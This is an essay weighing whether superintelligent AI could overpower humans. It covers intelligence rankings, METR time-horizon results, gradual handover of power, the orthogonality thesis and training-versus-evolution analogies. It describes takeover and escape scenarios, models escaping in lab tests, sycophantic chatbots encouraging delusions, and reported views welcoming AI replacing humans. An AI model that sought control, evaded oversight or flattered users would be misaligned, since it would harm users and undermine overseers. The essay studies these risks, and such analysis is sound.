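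Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, two spent thinking and eight waiting for trial results. A mind that thinks a million times faster would cut the thinking to about a minute, but the drug would still take eight years. Kelly is right that the waiting remains, but it limits the pace of progress more than its direction. A better mind might need fewer trials because it chose them well, and it could run many at once. In mathematics and software, it could do most of the work without physical experiments.

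Experiments take time and money even in AI research. METR, which tests what AI models can do, studied a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further gain of 1 per cent, and spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The best agents were better value than people at small budgets but fell behind as the budget grew. Stronger models have since appeared, so the results are better evidence of how much time and money research takes than of the limits of current AI.

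A fast mind also depends on chips and electricity that people supply, and at first it can't handle physical objects itself. Above all, it needs people's consent or a way to act without it. A machine that designs a better battery can't build a factory if the planning committee refuses permission. Ngo thinks it is generally a safe bet that people in power will act if they see their position eroding, and he calls taking over the world very hard. An intelligent agent could still try to persuade, pay or deceive people, and intelligence helps with all three.

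How much time people would have to react depends partly on whether AI systems can improve their successors. Ngo asks whether a rise in an AI system's intelligence would raise the intelligence of the best successor it can build by a larger or a smaller amount. Suppose the first gain is 10 points on some scale. If each gain produces another that is 80 per cent as large, the gains shrink from 10 to 8 to 6.4 and never add up to more than 50. If each is 120 per cent as large, the gains keep growing until something else stops them.

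Ngo thinks there is a strong argument that this feedback will eventually make AI progress much faster, but he is less sure when. One system is less likely to leap suddenly ahead of the others because many developers are competing and the supply of computing power grows fairly steadily. METR has since found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That would be a large effect, but it wouldn't show whether each improvement will produce a bigger one.

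### Clever people with less clever bosses

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who debated the subject with Harris in *Debating the Future of AI* (2023), objects that clever people mostly work for less clever ones. If intelligence reliably led to power, he argues, physicists would run more governments.

Andreessen is largely right about humans. But the cleverest employee has the same kind of brain as her boss, and she can't copy herself a thousand times or work through the night for a year. Harris takes his evidence from species instead, where the gap in intelligence is wider and the less intelligent don't direct the more intelligent, as with chimpanzees and humans. A superintelligence would differ from its employers much more than a physicist differs from a minister. But like the physicist, it would start inside institutions that belong to somebody else, so Andreessen's comparison is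 a better guide to the early stages than to the later ones.

Bosses have power because they own things, the law backs their decisions, and other people do what they ask. None of this requires them to be clever, but a boss who can't check her staff's work has to take much of it on trust. For example, a minister with the formal authority to choose a reactor may still build whichever one her physicist recommends.

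### Whether minds can be ranked

Kelly objects, more basically, that "smarter than humans" doesn't mean anything. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, but nobody has evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly expects artificial minds to be just as uneven, because engineers can't optimise everything at once and a mind that does everything will lose to specialists.

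*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) had already parodied this kind of reasoning. Dated 1 April, it offers seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Ngo cites the joke in his interview with Filan. Size has several dimensions, such as height, width and weight, and no single test determines when one thing is bigger than another, yet some machines are obviously bigger than people. Ngo calls a single scale of intelligence "a good first approximation" and hopes for a better theory. He observes that the industrial revolution greatly increased people's use of energy although nobody had a precise concept of energy when it began.

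The parody works for a container ship, which is bigger than a person in every dimension, but not for a flagpole, which is taller but much thinner. A superintelligence would, by definition, exceed humans in every dimension of intelligence, so the phrase "more intelligent than humans" would make sense if one existed. Kelly can still reply that engineers will only ever build machines that exceed humans in some dimensions and fall short in others.

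Harris thinks developers will build general AI by combining specialised abilities. The calculator in a phone already beats everybody at arithmetic, and nobody would give a general AI system a worse one, so such a system would be superhuman in many respects from the start. Kelly accepts that machines as a class can outdo an individual's physical achievements, though no single machine can do everything an average person does. This concedes more than he seems to think, because if a class of specialised AI systems could do all the work on which human power rests, people would be in much the same position as if one system did it.

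Kelly also sees no evidence that intelligence can grow without limit, and asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. But the argument only requires that intelligence can go well beyond the human level. Harris, in the TED talk that DigitalCast transcribes, calls that overwhelmingly likely. He can't prove it, but the human brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the best possible mind met those limits.

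A newer form of the objection is harder to dismiss. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, by the goals that an agent can achieve in different environments. They conclude that any single score is arbitrary, because there are so many possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them. So nobody can plot intelligence as an exponential curve without first justifying the scale, and Ngo's question about successors has the same problem. They expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman at some tasks, worse than people at others, and capable of brilliance and absurd mistakes within the same task. They think this is much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually everything.

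A strange mind can still be a capable one. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. A single ridiculous error or a single high IQ score is poor evidence of a system's overall ability.

The history of humans and other animals supports them on this point but weakens their case against the argument as a whole. Human intelligence is strange too compared with that of a swallow, which can find its way across continents without a map. Humans came to dominate because they were better at organising and inventing things, and it made no difference that they were worse at navigating or remembering where acorns are buried. Ngo's argument requires AI systems to surpass people only at the kinds of task that keep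 people in control, so a strange intelligence could meet his condition without ever being a superintelligence. People might be able to use its blind spots to resist it, if they found them in time and the system didn't learn to cover them.

### How much AI agents do unaided

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds about half the time. A task's length is the time skilled people need to complete it, and METR uses a large set of tasks, mostly in software. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, managed tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours.

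In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered this much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Kelly claimed that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially but its performance was not. These results show that performance is growing exponentially too, at least on this measure.

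In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Progress is quickest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports.

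Ordinary work is messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents there complete much shorter tasks than METR's chart would suggest, and that the gap is widening. He still calls their abilities impressive. Together, these findings roughly match the strange intelligence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict, which is very strong at well-defined work and weaker at judging what is worth doing. Running a company or a country depends heavily on that kind of judgement, so present systems are probably not yet better than people at keeping control.

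### Power that people hand over

An agent doesn't have to be better than people at seizing power if people give it power. Ngo describes two kinds of disaster. In one, which he associates with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, a single system makes technological breakthroughs that let it take control. In the other, which he takes from Christiano, AI systems gain influence within the existing economy by "taking or being given control" of companies and institutions. For example, a firm might let an agent draft its contracts, then negotiate them, then sign them, because each step saves money and the previous one went well.

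Unlike birds, which never chose to give humans control of anything, people can hand power to a more intelligent system voluntarily. This is reassuring in one way, because people can also refuse. But it also means that the resistance Ngo expects from powerful people may not come, because someone who delegates a task usually feels more powerful afterwards.

AI systems can still do more than people are willing to delegate to them. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that would take skilled people about 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that such results won't by themselves persuade American companies to give AI control.

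Competition makes it harder to hold AI back. Vinge thought every advance in automation brings such a compelling economic or military advantage that banning it merely ensures someone else gets there first. A reader of *AGI safety from first principles* makes a similar point about Ngo's picture of humans on one side and machines on the other. The reader argues that people in conflict with each other would enlist AI systems as allies, remove the systems' constraints and give them more resources, since they might trust the AI more than they trust their human enemies.

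Harris's change of mind about autonomous weapons shows how strong this pressure can be. He has warned about superintelligence for years, and he used to think such weapons were bad almost by definition. In the Big Think video, he says he no longer believes this. He thinks China is guaranteed to try to build them, and that machines may come to make fewer mistakes than people about when to kill, in which case using them would be better than "keeping a monkey in the loop".

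People can take back power they have given to AI systems only while they can manage without those systems. In Christiano's scenario, the critical moment comes when society depends on AI systems so heavily that it could not recover if they all failed together. After that, Ngo writes, the systems would no longer have an incentive to obey human laws. He told Filan that he doesn't expect engineers to be able to build in a stopping point before then. Regulators or governments would have to decide how much control AI systems should have while the systems were still working well.

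## Whether a more intelligent mind would have better values

Many people expect a more intelligent machine to be a more moral one. Myers and Everett tested this in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), which reports nine studies with 3,895 participants. In some of them, people rated an AI system with roughly the capabilities of current ones, then rated it again after reading that a breakthrough had made it much more intelligent. The second time, they thought it was more moral, although they had read nothing new about its values, and they also thought it was more dangerous.

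If intelligence brought good values, the argument's third premise would be false. A superintelligence might begin with aims that conflicted with human interests, but it would correct them as it grew wiser, and people could give it power without much worry.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard reply to the hope that a more intelligent mind would have better values. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. Nearly every point on it is a possible agent, including a brilliant one that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

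Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. He says "more or less" to allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It doesn't imply that minds with strange goals are likely, or that every goal is equally easy to build in. It also doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be unpredictable. Bostrom points out that you can predict a good deal about an agent if you know who designed it and what they wanted it to do, provided they were good at their job.

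Critics complain that people who worry about AI forget these limits. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses them of arguing that unfriendly AI is possible and then talking as if they had shown that it was probable. It criticises the researcher Stuart Armstrong for arguing only against the view that all superintelligences designed by humans would share one of a small set of goals. A critic of Armstrong might hold only the weaker view that most intelligent machines would turn out to be decent.

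Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* sets out a weak form of the thesis, in which some possible agent pursues paperclips. The strong form adds that this agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or bad at reflecting on itself. Even the strong form doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build such an agent. Under the thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, so people who expect a superintelligence to be good need another reason, such as the way its makers trained it.

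### The correct number of stones

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine intelligent alien birds who evolved to feel that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. To them, thirteen is correct and nine is wrong. A male bird can't believe that aliens from elsewhere would go on living in incorrect nests once they had thought about it properly. A female bird tells him that "thirteen is correct" is a true answer to a question that their own kind are born asking, and that aliens who never ask it haven't got the answer wrong.

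He then argues that a species rich enough to travel between the stars could put the right number of stones in every nest for a tiny fraction of its wealth. She replies that correct nests aren't on the aliens' list of priorities at all. The aliens might well take up new goals, but they would have no reason to choose that one.

An earlier parable, Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), has a machine in it. The Pebblesorters live to make correct heaps of pebbles, though they can't say what makes a heap correct. A great leader once declared that 91 was correct, and centuries passed before educated opinion turned against him. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. (The reader may work out that 19 times 103 is 1,957, so the number isn't prime.)

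The Pebblesorters are about to build AI, and a few relativists warn that it might prefer heaps of 8. Everyone else finds this absurd, since an AI with a brain the size of a planet would surely see that 8 is wrong. As evidence, they point out that their civilisation has agreed on larger and larger heaps as it has advanced, while their nearest animal relatives make heaps of only two or three, and fish make none.

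The Pebblesorters' mistake is easy to make, since intelligence did help them find primes. But it helped only because they already wanted to make prime heaps. A reader of the parable replied that a superintelligence would immediately understand what the Pebblesorters meant by "correct", so it would never make a heap of 8 if they told it to make correct heaps. That is a fair point. A machine that already wanted to do what people meant by "good" could probably work out what they meant better than they could.

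Another reader objected that the story presupposes relativism, which is more or less true. Nobody reading it thinks prime heaps really matter, so it can't show that nothing really matters. Someone in severe pain has a reason to think pain is bad before hearing any theory of ethics, but nobody has a comparable reason to care about a heap of thirteen stones.

### Understanding without caring

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue for the thesis directly. They ask readers to imagine a parent who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. The parent may find the cubes boring but will still work out how to make them, because the family has to eat. A different mind could do the same calculations without having a family to feed. It would do whatever led to the most cubes, and the thought that cubes are boring would no more stop it than it stops the parent.

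Yudkowsky and Soares think a more intelligent mind could become much better than people at working out which action is morally best, yet not use the answer to decide what to do. They compare this to humour, where a machine might predict exactly which jokes you will laugh at without finding any of them funny.

Similarly, a skilled fraudster knows how a lonely widow feels and uses that knowledge to empty her bank account. But the fraudster usually weighs her feelings against a strong desire for money, and may feel some guilt, while the cube-maker would have nothing to weigh against its goal of making cubes.

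### Whether cleverer people are better people

Andreessen has more faith in intelligence. In an essay for his firm, a16z, he says smarter people are better at many things, including resolving conflicts and understanding other people's perspectives. These are both skills, though, and a fraudster needs to understand other people's perspectives as much as a nurse does.

Research on whether intelligent people behave better is mixed. The best evidence that they do comes from Sweden. Elinder and Erixson (2023), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, matched the military test scores of 1.2 million people, nearly all men, with official records of what they did later in life. Those who scored one standard deviation (about 15 IQ points) higher were 41 per cent more likely to give to charity, 30 per cent more likely to vote and 14 per cent more likely to have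 an eco-friendly car.

When Elinder and Erixson compared twins, who share a family background and many of their genes, these figures fell to 26, 11 and 13 per cent. A real link still seems likely, but the measures are weak. A single gift of about $20 in four years counted as giving to charity, and people vote for many reasons, including selfish ones. Earlier experiments, in which people decided how much money to share, gave conflicting results.

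Surveys of people's values don't agree much better. Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, studied 1,320 people and found that those with higher cognitive ability had weaker moral intuitions. The participants described their own values. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* suggests that the cause might run the other way, with intellectual work attracting people who already reject strong moral intuitions. *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, which uses British data on 15,874 people, links lower intelligence in childhood to more racism in adulthood, largely through conservative ideology. The two findings needn't conflict, because someone who feels less loyalty to her own group may also feel less hostility towards other groups.

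Even a strong link between intelligence and good values in humans would be weak evidence about machines. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review of research since 1941, draws on the idea that people learn many of their tools for moral thinking from others, and that these tools can be faulty or missing. A clever child usually has someone who loves her and teaches her to share, which gives her good values to reason from, but a machine might have nothing like that. Myers and Everett report that more capable AI models tend to fit human moral intuitions better, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Capable models without that training don't show the same fit.

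### Why a genius might question its goals

In his debate with Harris, Andreessen asked why a machine clever enough to turn the world into paperclips would never wonder whether paperclips were worth making. People often question their own goals. A 40-year-old lawyer may decide she has spent her life on the wrong things and retrain as a teacher, and it would be odd if a far greater mind couldn't do the same.

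In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the case for AI as a threat to human existence is invalid because the meaning of "intelligence" changes between its premises. They reduce the case to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis). They accept both. But in their view, a machine would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, to escape human control, and the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal.

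Müller and Cannon illustrate this with games. A chess program is superhuman at chess but threatens nobody, because it can't consider anything beyond the board. An adult playing chess with a small child can remember that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon then imagine a hugely improved Go program that is supposedly dangerous because it can think that it won't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently can't think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They call this limit on its thinking arbitrary.

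Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that there is no line between instrumental and general intelligence. A program whose goal is to win at Go can consider any thought that a person can, without having to accept it. Greater intelligence, for example, makes a mind less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the program accepts that killing everyone would be bad depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false. If it means "reduces happiness", the program can agree that the claim is true and carry on, because happiness isn't its goal.

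Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would lead to fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. It might switch if a more powerful machine promised to maintain a mountain of paperclips in return for help with ecosystems, and threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find otherwise, but then it would be giving up its goal for the sake of paperclips.

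The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips couldn't rise above that goal. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal. He concedes that this is slightly circular, since it assumes that a mind can have such a fixed final goal.

I think that's the right concession.

Häggström's machine has a single clear goal, whereas the lawyer has dozens of conflicting ones, and she changes her life because some of them give her reason to criticise the others. A machine with a similar mixture of motives might well revise its goals, as Müller and Cannon expect. But it would judge them by its other motives, which might lead it to adopt goals that no human would want.

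### If there are moral truths

The most serious reason to hope that a superintelligence would be benevolent comes from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If "cruelty is wrong" is true in roughly the way "91 isn't prime" is true, a more intelligent mind should be better at discovering it. Many philosophers have also thought that moral knowledge motivates people to act on it. Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly. Myers and Everett cite Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau for the modern view that any rational agent who grasps a moral reason will be motivated by it.

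The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from consistency alone. He argued that any agent needs freedom to pursue its goals. If it claims a right to that freedom simply because it is an agent, it contradicts itself by denying the same right to others. If this argument works, a superintelligence would have to respect people even if it had no affection for them. Its weak point is the assumption that an agent must claim such a right, since a machine could want its freedom and defend it without doing so.

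Häggström points out that the hope for better values in a more intelligent mind needs three things to be true. There must be moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent mind must be able to learn them, and learning them must make it act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If each part had a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the parts before it were true, the chance of all three being true would be about 34 per cent. Häggström is sceptical that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, and concludes that this possibility lowers the risk without removing it.

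Bostrom thinks his thesis could hold even if moral truths exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation, or might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand morality fully. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still be excellent at planning, including scheduling all his dentist's appointments for Tuesdays.

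Müller and Cannon could fairly object that this makes the thesis true by defining intelligence narrowly. But the narrow definition is the useful one for safety, because the danger would come from the machine's planning.

Armstrong suggested to Häggström that the goals of reflective machines might settle into a limited number of end points, rather than converging on one true morality or varying without limit. The end point a machine reached would depend on its starting goals, so its makers would need to choose starting goals that lead to a good one.

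### If its values really were better

A superintelligence with better values than people have might still be dangerous to them. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers what would follow if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, under which everyone should maximise pleasure and minimise suffering, no matter whose. As Häggström recounts, a superintelligence that acted on this morality would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Doing so would kill everyone, because human brains are far from that arrangement.

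Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and let the machine use the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, for pleasure. A strict maximiser would have no reason to agree, since our galaxy could hold hedonium too. People could therefore secure the compromise only while they could still choose the machine's values.

A superintelligence that cared as much about a hen's suffering as about a person's might close every poultry farm in the world within a month. Many people would call this moral progress. It would also put farm workers out of a job and deprive poor families of cheap protein, and neither group would have a way to appeal.

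Müller and Cannon mention the possibility that human extinction would be ethically best. They don't advocate it, and they add that it might not involve harming anyone, but they think such an outcome could hardly be called a "risk". That is an odd way to use the word, since a patient is still in danger when a doctor rightly gives the last ventilator to someone else.

Better values might also make people safer. If the true morality includes a right not to be killed, a superintelligence that followed it would not kill people, no matter how much pleasure it could create using their atoms. If a machine did kill everyone, most people would take that as proof that its values weren't better. This is reasonable, but it assumes that human moral judgement is sound.

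In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) argue that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one, because humanity includes sadists and has a poor moral record. They also examine arguments that evolution undermines human values. If you learned that someone had slipped you a pill that made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, you would no longer have good reason to believe it, though it might still be true (one species does grow there). Natural selection may have worked like the pill, by giving people whatever values helped their ancestors have children, whether or not those values were correct.

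Some versions of the argument target only certain values. The philosopher François Jaquet argues that people favour their own species because of tribal instincts, which would make the preference unjustified. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that evolutionary explanations undermine the justification for selfish values but not for universal benevolence. A machine that accepted both arguments would be somewhat closer to Bostrom's maximiser of pleasure.

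Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial, but even an unsound argument could persuade an AI system. They describe how a system might behave well throughout training, then come across such an argument after deployment and drop values its makers had counted on. It might go too far and also give up the belief that friends and family matter. Hiding the arguments probably wouldn't help, because an intelligent system could find them on the internet, or notice they were missing and wonder why someone had hidden them.

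The same doubt applies to the machine's values, however. They would come from a training process that nobody designed to track moral truth, so the machine would have no obvious reason to trust them more than people trust theirs. Even if human values are a poor standard, the machine's may be no better.

### Welcoming a successor

Some people would accept humans being replaced by AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked listeners to imagine that AI systems take over and kill everyone. "I mean, is it so bad?" he says, according to *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. He thinks it is arrogant to suppose that humans should be the final form of intelligent life, since they succeeded earlier forms. The same page quotes a New York Times account of an argument in which Larry Page, a co-founder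 of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against the digital life of the future.

Sutton's charge of arrogance doesn't address most people's reason for objecting. You can object to someone killing your children without believing that your children are the highest form of life. His view also doesn't refute the argument that a greater intelligence is dangerous, because he accepts that it might kill everyone and denies only that this would be so terrible.

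An outcome can be dangerous to humans without being bad overall, and vice versa. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, a universe full of hedonium would be deadly for people but wonderful overall. A docile superintelligence that helped people run ever larger and cheaper poultry farms would be safe for them, but quite possibly terrible overall, because so many birds would suffer.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds of every kind, including digital ones, and think humanity should build superintelligence someday. But they doubt that the first one, if built hastily, would be conscious or would want to fill the universe with conscious minds. Soares tells a story in which an AI kills everyone, including young alien civilisations, and uses galaxy after galaxy to put on wonderfully complex puppet shows, no two alike, with nobody left to watch.

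This is their answer to people who would gladly step aside for something greater. They argue that most possible minds wouldn't share the tolerance that leads people like Page to welcome them, so handing the future to one could end the variety that its admirers hope for. Their confidence in such a bad outcome depends on claims about how training shapes a machine's goals, and someone who rejects those claims may be more hopeful. But even a person willing to be replaced has reason to ask what the successor wants and whether it could enjoy anything at all.

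## Whether makers can settle the values of what they make

Unlike birds, which have no say in what humans want, people who build a superintelligence would have some influence over what it wants. Developers choose what an AI system learns from, reward the behaviour they like, test the result and can scrap it if they aren't satisfied. If they could reliably choose its values, careful developers would have little reason to fear that those values would diverge from human interests, which is the argument's third premise.

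Harris thinks that making a greater intelligence would give people very little control over its values. In the interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he says that anyone reassured by being its maker isn't taking intelligence seriously. Evolution, in a sense, made humans and programmed them to survive and have children, yet they have spent much of their time on other things.

### What natural selection produced

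Over many generations, natural selection favored genes solely for how many surviving offspring they led to. Yet it gave animals desires that usually led to offspring in the conditions of the time, such as desires for sex, sweet food and the respect of the group, rather than a desire for as many offspring as possible. Then humans became clever enough to change the conditions. A couple who want sex but no baby can now use contraception, and a monk can give up sex and children for the sake of God. These people are pursuing what they care about, which was never the number of their descendants, and nothing has gone wrong with them. Harris says that if men did care about that number, they would find donating to a sperm bank the most rewarding thing they could do, since they could have hundreds of children without paying for any of them.

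Soares makes the same comparison with food in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). A taste for sugar and fat led early humans to eat fairly healthily because they couldn't get much of either, but their descendants invented Oreos and Doritos. The gap between what people liked and what was good for them already existed in early humans, but an observer would have had trouble spotting it, except perhaps by watching someone eat a honeycomb.

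A developer who rewards helpful answers might similarly get a system that wants something else, such as users' approval, which leads to helpful answers most of the time. While the system is weak, nobody can tell whether it wants to help or wants approval. With more intelligence and more options, it might find ways of winning approval that have little to do with helping.

The comparison shows that a process can reward one thing and produce a mind that wants another. But it is a single case, and the divergence is incomplete. Most people still want children and love the ones they have, and with more than 8 billion people alive, humans have so far done well at reproducing, which is what natural selection rewards.

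### Whether anyone designs an AI system

Andreessen rejects the comparison altogether. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him as calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and software that people control like any other technology, not a living thing that billions of years of evolution have primed to fight for survival.

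He is right that no language model descends from ancestors who fought over food. But the comparison requires only that training, like natural selection, can reward one thing and instil another, which could happen without any struggle for survival. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of writing by people, who do have animal instincts.

Andreessen's point about control depends on how people make AI. A programmer who writes an accounting program decides what each line does, whereas developers of a language model write a program that trains the model. The model begins as a huge collection of random numbers. The training program gives it some text, has it predict the next word, and slightly adjusts all the numbers in ways that would have improved the prediction. After very many repetitions, the model predicts text very well. Developers then train it on examples of good answers,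 ask people which of two answers they prefer, and reward reasoning that reaches the right answer, for example to a maths problem. Each of these steps changes the numbers again, but nobody writes a value into the model at any point.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes language models as "grown, not built", and Soares uses nearly the same words. He told Clearer Thinking that when a model tries to escape during a laboratory test, nobody can search the code for a line about escaping and switch it off. When a version of ChatGPT flattered its users too much, OpenAI instructed it to stop, but by his account this largely failed. However, OpenAI withdrew that version within days, and robins have no comparable power over people.

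Training differs from natural selection, and some of the differences favour the makers. Carlsmith describes one in a 2025 essay replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, which he wrote shortly before taking a job at Anthropic. Natural selection couldn't have made early humans care about reproductive fitness as such, because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model learns what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" from human writing before developers do much to shape its conduct. Carlsmith thinks a concept the model already has is more likely to end up among its motives, though a model can understand honesty without being honest.

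The other difference is that developers can run experiments to look for values they didn't intend, which natural selection didn't do. Carlsmith points out that someone able to experiment on Stone Age people could easily have discovered that they didn't value fitness for its own sake.

Dog breeding may be a better comparison, since breeders choose which puppies to breed from. They turned the descendants of wolves into animals that mostly like people. They also bred French bulldogs for flat faces, which unintentionally gave the dogs trouble breathing. But breeders had many generations to notice their mistakes, and the dogs were never able to outwit them.

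### The counting argument

Harris has another reason to doubt that makers will get the values they want. In the interview with The Singju Post, he says that many different chess engines can beat him, so there must also be many possible kinds of superhuman mind. He thinks far more of them would be at odds with human well-being than in line with it. If so, whichever one people build will probably be at odds with it.

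The last step assumes that building a mind is like drawing one at random. Builders regularly make houses even though most ways of piling up bricks don't produce one, so the rarity of a result among all the possibilities doesn't show that people trying to produce it will fail.

The argument is stronger if we count only the minds that the same training could produce. Suppose a chatbot learns from users who click "thumbs up" on answers they like, and none of those users is psychotic. Their clicks are consistent with both a system that wants to help people and one that wants to flatter them. Soares uses this example to explain how chatbots could later encourage delusions in vulnerable users, even though their makers never wanted that. There may be an enormous number of minds that behave alike in training and differently afterwards, and only some of them would be safe.

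Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, objected that this way of reasoning would also show that neural networks can't learn anything general. A network that has to answer yes or no to 1,024 questions, and is trained on 900 of them, could answer the rest in 2 to the power of 124 ways, or about 20 trillion trillion trillion. All of these fit the training perfectly, but only one gets every remaining answer right. A network picked at random from these would do no better on new questions than a coin toss. Real networks usually do much better, because training tends to find patterns that carry over to new cases.

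This objection defeats the counting argument as it stands, because a count of possible minds doesn't give a probability until somebody explains which of them training is likely to produce. But the objection doesn't show that training produces the values people want. "Say what the user likes to hear" is also a pattern that carries over to new cases, and it may be easier to learn than "do what is good for the user". Soares suspects that models mostly pick up shallow drives of this sort, which correlate with what developers want but aren't the same.

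### Whether good behaviour is evidence

The two sides disagree about what the behaviour of trained systems shows about their values. Most chatbots are helpful most of the time, but Soares told Clearer Thinking that this isn't evidence either way. Somebody watching early humans could have believed that they cared about reproduction itself, or that they cared about other things and would one day invent contraception. Both theories predict that early humans would have plenty of children, so seeing them do so couldn't show which was right. He thinks the odd cases are more informative. When asked, chatbots will say that a person showing signs of psychosis should get some sleep, yet some have told such people that they are the chosen one.

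Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often count bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour in such situations as evidence that it is easier than they feared.

He is right about the logic, but successes and failures needn't carry equal weight as evidence. Suppose you think a model is equally likely to have good values or only imitate them, and you give it an unfamiliar test that a model with good values would pass 90 per cent of the time and an imitator 60 per cent. A pass should raise your confidence that its values are good from 50 to 60 per cent, while a failure should lower it to 20 per cent. Soares therefore has good reason to look harder at the failures, though a long run of varied successes would still count for a lot. A test that an imitator would be certain to pass wouldn't change your confidence at all,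 and he thinks ordinary helpfulness is such a test.

### How human the values need to be

Carlsmith concedes to the pessimists that today's methods quite plausibly give models strange, inhuman motives, and he finds some of the reasoning researchers have recorded from them fairly creepy. But he doubts that strange motives must lead to disaster.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system with many different preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy. More matter and energy would always let it do slightly better, so it would have a reason to take everything. Carlsmith replies that having a reason to do something isn't always enough to make you do it. You may want more money and still not rob a bank, because you think stealing is wrong, because you might go to prison, or because you are happy enough as you are. An AI system could have similar reasons not to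 take over the world. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares can ignore these only because they imagine a system so dominant that taking over would have almost no downside for it. A superintelligence might be that dominant, but the systems that come before it need not be.

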